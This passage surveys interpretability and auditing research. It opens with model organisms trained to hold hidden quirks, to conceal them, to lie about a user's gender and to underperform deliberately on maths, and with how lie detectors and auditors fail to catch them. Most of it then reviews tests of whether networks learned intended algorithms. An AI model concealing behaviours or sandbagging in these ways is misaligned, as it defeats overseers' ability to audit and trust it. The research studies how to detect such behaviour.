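Szablewski and colleagues showed that the training method can strongly affect how easy a quirk is to find, even when the behaviour is the same. They trained 61 models with seven methods and adjusted the training so that, for each quirk, nearly all the models showed it about equally often. Four interpretability methods still gave widely different results, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find varied by quirk. The researchers also trained fresh models on the outputs of the first ones.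 An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the first models but only 16.3% in the fresh ones. The researchers suggest that the first models carry traces of the unnatural text they trained on, which the fresh models never saw.

The validity criteria may explain part of this variation. When Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of these models, one interpretability method worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. In their own medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. Models with better medical accuracy revealed more about the race bias, while models that were better at conversation revealed less about the gender bias. These are correlations, so they don't show whether repairing a model would make its bias easier or harder to find.

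Training on documents can also disturb beliefs unrelated to the trait. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents about four of the AuditBench behaviours. The probability it assigned to Harry Potter being a real person rose from 1% to 55%, and its preferences between pairs of items became much less decisive. The damage was smaller when they trained an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and added the resulting change in weights to the finished model. The Harry Potter probability then reached only 25%. But in Llama 3.3 70B, this method also made the planted behaviours much weaker before concealment training.

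*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that fine-tuned model organisms often took incompatible positions on subjects including AI safety and their own nature when researchers sampled their answers repeatedly, while leading commercial models rarely did. If a model's stated views change from one sample to the next, it is hard to conclude that it has a stable objective.

### Whether the model believes what it was taught

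Tests of lie detectors need the most demanding kind of evidence. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts a definition under which a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is therefore lying if it still believes that the sky is blue, but not if it has come to believe that the sky is green or has learned a reflex with no belief behind it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that belief and motivation are about as hard to establish in fine-tuned models as in ordinary ones.

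Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence of belief. They count *AuditBench* among the studies that did not try to verify belief. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues do argue that their models knew about their behaviours, because many confessed before concealment training. Confessions are weak evidence for the models trained on documents, since a model trained on thousands of reports about its own flattery could repeat them without having noticed anything about itself. Most of the models trained on conversations did not confess reliably even before concealment training.

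Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with stronger evidence of belief. Some treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. The rest have behaviours adapted from *AuditBench*. All 13 write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

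The models' training examples also included written reasoning, so the models might have learned to produce such reasoning without it affecting their answers. The researchers therefore tested the gender and maths models on new tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. One task was to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective shows the speaker's gender. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the planted gender 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 78% of the time. On 94% of new problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. A score below 100% isn't evidence that a model lacks the belief, because some questions also have a good answer that doesn't depend on it. For the seven models adapted from *AuditBench*, the only evidence came from their written reasoning.

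Three detectors that had worked well on models instructed to lie did much worse on these trained models. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. Fine-tuning was not the only cause, since two of the three also did poorly when the researchers produced the gender behaviour with instructions instead of training.

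A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected for reasoning that reveals the model's belief. Some advantage of this kind is hard to avoid, because researchers must find out what a model believes before they can prove it is lying, and a method that can do this is already a kind of lie detector. The test therefore leaves out any lies that no available method can expose.

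### How wrong labels distort a detection rate

Suppose a fraction *w* of the models in a test lack the trait that their label gives them. An auditor names the planted trait in a fraction *h* of the models that have it and a fraction *f* of those that don't. The measured detection rate is then

(1 − *w*)*h* + *wf*

Wrong labels lower the auditor's measured rate if *f* is below the true rate, *h*, and raise it if *f* is above *h*. For example, if *h* is 80% and *w* is 25%, an auditor that names the trait in 4% of the models without it gets a measured rate of 61%, while one that names it in all of them gets 85%.

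The second auditor resembles the method in the earlier example that always reported the textbook rule, but it need not be guessing. In *AuditBench*, auditors that asked models to continue pieces of text found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of models that had been trained on documents and then given the milder concealment training. A model trained to predict documents about a behaviour may write more such documents even if it never behaves that way. An auditor that reads them would name the planted trait and be marked correct.

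Mistakes about the comparison models also distort the false alarm rate. If a supposedly clean model already flatters its users, the test records a false alarm when an auditor reports the flattery and a correct answer when the auditor misses it.

A label can also be correct but incomplete. In the first version of *AuditBench*, some models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the audits they scanned and traced it to faulty examples in the stricter concealment training. They corrected the examples, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an auditor who reported only this behavior would have scored zero despite describing the model correctly.

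Nobody knows the value of *w* for the 13 Qwen models that Kane and colleagues checked. If the seven that passed really have their traits, *w* could be anything from zero to 6/13 (about 46%).

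## Tests that separate the intended rule from its rivals

Testing a network on more examples like its training data rarely shows whether it learned the intended rule or a rival. A better test uses distinguishing inputs, on which two hypotheses about the network predict different outputs, or checks the network's steps directly. The table lists six such tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the researcher needs | Result that counts against the rule | Most it can establish |
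|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld cases | Control over the training data | Errors on cases that the rest of the data determine | Sample agreement on inputs where the rivals fail |
| Transfer | Related tasks to train on | No head start on tasks that reuse the rule's steps | Indirect evidence of algorithmic agreement |
| Prediction from a circuit | A description of how the circuit works | An error that the circuit implies and the rule forbids | Evidence for one algorithm, or a clear failure of functional equivalence |
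| Step-by-step validation | A complete explanation of the network | A mismatch at any step | Approximate algorithmic agreement on one distribution |
| Deductive estimate | An explanation precise enough to calculate with | A calculated accuracy below 100% | The rate of agreement on a whole distribution, without sampling |
| Proof | A network simple enough to trace by hand | An input for which the trace gives a wrong answer | Functional equivalence, and sometimes algorithmic agreement |

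### Withholding part of the rule

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together at every step. In the main experiment, each cell's next value is the parity of the cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. Gray withheld one entry by leaving predictions out of the training loss wherever its pattern occurred.

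Similar patterns are no help in guessing the missing entry. Suppose it is 010, for which the correct output is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one bit, 110, 000 and 011, all give 0. The three that differ in two bits give 1, and the one that differs in all three gives 0. If a pattern that differs in *d* bits votes with weight *w*(*d*), the net vote for the correct output is

−3*w*(1) + 3*w*(2) − *w*(3)

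This cannot be positive if closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones. Gray proves that several standard interpolation methods, including nearest neighbours and random forests, must get the entry wrong.

The transformer has other evidence because it predicts four steps in a row and feeds each prediction into the next. A wrong value in a withheld cell causes errors in nearby cells one step later, and those errors do count in training. Gray confirmed that two steps are enough to determine all the withheld values.

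After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 networks had recovered the missing entry, meaning they reached at least 70% accuracy on it. Gray then trained ten new networks for each of the six entries that none had recovered, this time for 220 passes, and 47 of the 60 succeeded. The 60 networks averaged 71.5% accuracy on the withheld entry, compared with 0% for interpolation. Beating 0% shows little, since a coin toss would be right half the time. But all ten networks succeeded for four of the six entries, which chance does not explain.

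The indirect evidence also matters for a more complicated automaton. With 8 of its 32 patterns withheld, networks that predicted four steps averaged 96.7% accuracy on those patterns. Networks that predicted one step averaged 63.1%, about what they would get by always giving the most common answer.

Gray's second task withholds one ordered pair of operations from training. The network receives five numbers between 0 and 63, such as 9, 15, 12, 14 and 1. The first four come from a calculation whose operations and intermediate result are hidden. Here, 9 XOR 15 is 6, and 6 OR 12 is 14, where XOR and OR act on each binary digit separately. The network must output the two operations, the intermediate result 6, and the result of applying the second operation to 6 and the last number, which is 7. The seven possible operations form 49 ordered pairs, and each network trained on 48 of them.

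| Withheld pair | Transformer | Best interpolation method | Search using operation tables learned from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 13.8% | 100% |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% | 7.2% | 99.8% |
| OR, then AND | 12.3% | 0.4% | 100% |

The transformer beat interpolation on all 49 pairs, averaging 41.8% against interpolation's 4.3%. But the last column shows that the training data contained nearly everything needed for a perfect score. The networks scored between 88% and 94% on the pairs they had trained on, whichever pair was missing, so these scores did little to predict how they would do on the missing one.

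Gray attributes the low score for right shift to a remaining shortcut. A right shift drops the last binary digit, so 12 and 13 both become 6. Because different inputs give the same output, an approximate version of the operation can fit the training pairs but fail on the withheld one. Gray infers this from the pattern of scores and does not identify the approximation inside the network.

Success on a withheld case rules out the rivals that must fail on it, but it is little evidence of what steps the network uses. Gray examined two of the successful automaton networks and concluded that they compute parity, without claiming that the circuit is the only one that fits. Testing a small network this way takes little work. Testing a language model would require removing every example of the withheld case from an enormous body of text and retraining the model.

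### How quickly a network learns related tasks

*Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025) proposes identifying a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns a new task. For example, a network that finds parity by counting the ones in a string should quickly learn to report whether there are more than two, while a network that keeps only a running parity bit should take longer because it doesn't have the count.

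In a toy experiment, learning speed distinguished networks that computed the same arithmetic function with different algorithms. Comparing the networks' weights and activations did not reveal the difference, and neither did decoding quantities from the activations. In a second experiment, image networks learned to classify ellipses that varied in area, colour and circularity. Some networks had separate detectors for area and circularity, and others had detectors that responded to both together. Learning speed again distinguished the two types, which the standard analyses failed to do.

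This test is one of the easier ones to try on a large model because it needs only a short training run for each new task and doesn't require finding the algorithm's parts inside the network. But learning speed also depends on the training method, and a language model may already have been trained on the new task, so fast learning may not come from the algorithm in question. Slow learning can be ambiguous too, as it was with Vafa and colleagues' orbit network, which may have used Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's law.

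### Predicting errors from a circuit

Researchers who understand a circuit should be able to predict where it will fail before they test it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call this kind of prediction the strongest form of evaluation. They want claims about a network's mechanism to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of interpretability methods currently meets all three standards.

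OpenAI researchers made such a prediction for a circuit that closes lists in Python code. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections and its role is easier to trace. One task was to close a simple list with one bracket and a list inside another list with two. The circuit works in three steps:

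1. Detect each opening bracket.
2. Average the detector's value over all the symbols so far, and treat the result as the depth of nesting.
3. Predict two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold, and one if it is below.

The average number of opening brackets per symbol falls as the text gets longer, even if the nesting stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the circuit predicts a single closing bracket when this average is below 0.15. After ten symbols, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit is right in both cases. After 40 symbols, two opening brackets give only 0.05, and the circuit should wrongly predict a single closing bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list raises the average, so it should cause the opposite error.

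Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the full network, and both errors occurred. On long lists, the errors varied with the strength of the activation that stores the average. Many networks do worse on long inputs for other reasons, so the first error alone would be weak evidence for the circuit. The stray bracket is stronger evidence because it produces the opposite mistake, which a general weakness on long inputs would not explain.

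The intended rule, closing the brackets that are open, would produce neither error, so the network is not functionally equivalent to it. The researchers used the description of the circuit to find the inputs that prove this. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Those networks may average brackets in the same way, but the shared error does not prove it.

Each circuit took a researcher about a day to understand. The larger obstacle is that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's record of whether a string had opened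 with a single or double quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. This result is preliminary and comes from a four-layer network.

### Checking an explanation at every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out conditions that an explanation of a whole network should meet. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, and another translates back. The explanation then has to pass four checks at each step:

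1. **Prefix equivalence.** Run the network and the explanation separately up to this step. Their values should match after translation.
2. **Component equivalence.** Give this step of the explanation the network's own values from the step before. The results should match.
3. **Prefix replaceability.** Replace everything in the network up to this step with the explanation. The final output should stay the same.
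4. **Component replaceability.** Replace only this step. The final output should stay the same.

Each condition allows a small error rate, ε. The first, for example, is

Pr[translated activations after step *i* = explanation's value after step *i*] ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is over inputs from a chosen distribution. Checking steps one at a time is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on half of them. Interchange interventions compare only final outputs, whereas the first two checks also compare the values in between.

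Palumbo and colleagues applied the checks to a transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true or *y* is false", and the network must determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables meets them all. With ten conditions and five variables, the network was 99.76% accurate. Its first block gathers the two halves of each condition. In the second block, 34 neurons respond to whether particular assignments work, and strong activity in any of them makes the network output yes. The network therefore seems to test the 32 possible assignments. This is a legitimate algorithm for five variables, although much faster methods exist and 20 variables would have more than a million assignments.

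They tested two accounts of what makes the 34 neurons active:

| Account | Wrong about at least one neuron | Changes the network's answer when it replaces the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron is active if any assignment on its list works | 30.9% of inputs | 0.3% |
| A neuron follows a more complex condition, fitted as a decision tree | 18.2% | 1.3% |

A researcher who checked only outputs would have chosen the simpler account because it preserves the network's answers better, even though it describes the neurons much worse.

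The results also depend on what activation level stands for "active". Palumbo and colleagues had to use a strong activation. Without this adjustment, replacing the neurons changed the answer on 13.5% of inputs for the simpler account and 24.9% for the other.

The same issue limits their support for the Clock algorithm. They tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of a network for addition modulo 113 and found a perfect match. But for the step that adds the angles, they counted two values as the same if both had the same effect on all later steps. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, that step never matched. The perfect match is weak evidence that the network adds angles in the way the Clock requires.

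The checks are easy to run because they need only a set of test inputs. Producing a complete explanation to check is harder, and nobody has one for a large language model. More than one explanation may pass, and Palumbo and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### Calculating accuracy from the weights

If an explanation accounts for a network's success, a researcher should be able to use it to calculate the network's accuracy without running any examples. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks for testing this, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. Wu and colleagues' proofs for permutation networks had a similar aim, but a proof guarantees a lower bound on accuracy, while ARC accepts an estimate that could be too high or too low.

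ARC judges an estimate in two ways. One compares the estimate's error with the error from testing random inputs using the same amount of computation. The other, called surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the coincidences in the explanation that have to be read off from the weights and whatever remains unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

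The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understood the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

With two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second-largest is simply the smaller. The network gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores is

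*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the relative sizes of *a*₀ and *a*₁ guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only if the two numbers are almost the same. This happens for a fraction 1/(2π × 2,048) of inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas random testing would need tens of thousands of examples to be as precise. The explanation uses about 40 bits, more than half of them for the near-equality in the last two regions.

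Checking every region is not practical for the network with 432 weights because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC worked out what 5 of the network's 16 neurons compute. One computes the maximum of all the numbers so far except the latest, and others compute the maximum with some other number left out. Such maxima can solve the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

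ARC built a network by hand that uses this method for all ten positions, and it was 99% accurate. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them, so the trained network may use another method. ARC also could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of accuracy, and said that matching random testing on this network would be a major breakthrough. ARC has developed methods that compete with random testing on some other problems, and it has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights.

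### Proofs for infinitely many inputs

Unlike Weiss and colleagues' automaton extraction, a proof can rule out errors entirely, even for infinitely many inputs, if the network is simple enough. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtained simple networks by minimising

(bits needed to describe the network) + (bits needed to encode the training data using its predictions)

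A large network that memorises the data has a high first term, and a network that is too simple has a high second term.

One of their languages consists of strings of *n* `a`'s followed by *n* `b`'s. From 500 training strings with at most 22 of each letter, the search found a network with a single counter that goes up by 1 at each `a` and down by 1 at each `b`. For `aaabbb`, its values are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The counter is *k* after the *k*-th `a` and *n* − *k* after the *k*-th `b`, so for any *n* it reaches zero exactly at the last `b`. Lan and colleagues used this to prove that the network's predictions are correct to within one in a million at every position of every string in the language. The best ordinary recurrent network they trained was 99.8% accurate on the test strings.

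They also proved that another network, trained on only 400 pairs of small numbers, correctly adds binary numbers of any length. It reads both numbers from the right, one pair of digits at a time, and stores the carry in one unit. The carry correctly starts at zero, and if it is correct at one position, the network's arithmetic makes it correct at the next. The proof therefore rules out the failure that Barman and colleagues found in other addition networks, whose accuracy collapsed on numbers longer than those in training. It also shows that the unit stores the carry, which establishes algorithmic agreement with the method taught in schools.

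A proof can also reveal that a network uses an unexpected algorithm. In a third language, the number of `c`'s equals the number of `a`'s plus the number of `b`'s. Lan and colleagues expected a network to need two counters, but the search found one that uses a single counter for both letters.

A test also has to specify exactly what the network is claimed to have learned. For balanced brackets, the network provably never closes a bracket when none is open and never ends a string while one is still open. But the probability it gives to a new opening bracket falls as the nesting gets deeper, although the true probability is always 30%. The network has learned which symbols are allowed but not how likely they are.

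These proofs depend on networks small enough to trace by hand, and finding such networks takes a lot of computation. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. Their settings imply that each run evaluated about three billion candidates for most tasks. The search still failed to find a correct network for strings with two kinds of bracket. Lan and colleagues built a correct one by hand, and it scored better than the one the search found.

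### Training examples within the network's reach

Researchers can also choose training examples that make a model more likely to learn the intended algorithm, as Bench-Capon did with his single-failure cases. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that removing the hardest examples can have the same effect.

The task is to determine whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. Two-layer transformers got every pair right in almost all random test graphs like those in training, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains.

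The networks were large enough for the task. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can be correct on every graph in which no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. Each layer can take connections already found and join three of them end to end, which triples the distance. Two layers therefore reach nine steps, which is the distance between the ends of a ten-node chain. They also prove that if the weights are not negative, any such network fails on some graph in which two connected nodes are 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart.

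Under some further assumptions about symmetry, the weights of the simplified transformer split into two parts. One follows paths through the graph. The other ignores paths and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. Which part wins depends on the training graphs:

- If two connected nodes are too far apart for the first part to link them, only the second part can give the right answer, so training strengthens it.
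- If the graph is disconnected, the second part wrongly links busy nodes in separate pieces, so training weakens it.

The theory predicts that networks will learn to follow paths if the training set leaves out graphs with distances too long for them to handle. Ye and colleagues tested this on ordinary two-layer transformers by removing every graph with a distance greater than nine. These networks generalised to the pairs of chains, while networks trained on all the graphs did not. In a simplified one-layer transformer, where the researchers could measure the two parts directly, nearly all the weight went to the part that follows paths.

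Training graphs that were too easy also caused failures. A one-layer network can handle distances of up to three steps, but when Ye and colleagues trained one only on distances up to two, it failed on longer chains. Including a few training graphs with distances beyond three steps did no harm.

The evidence that ordinary transformers follow paths is still that their answers match that rule on a sample of graphs, though these are now graphs where counting edges fails. The filtering takes little effort, but it requires knowing how far the network can reach and how difficult each example is. A researcher can calculate both as distances for graph connectivity, but nobody has a comparable measure for most of what a language model learns from text.
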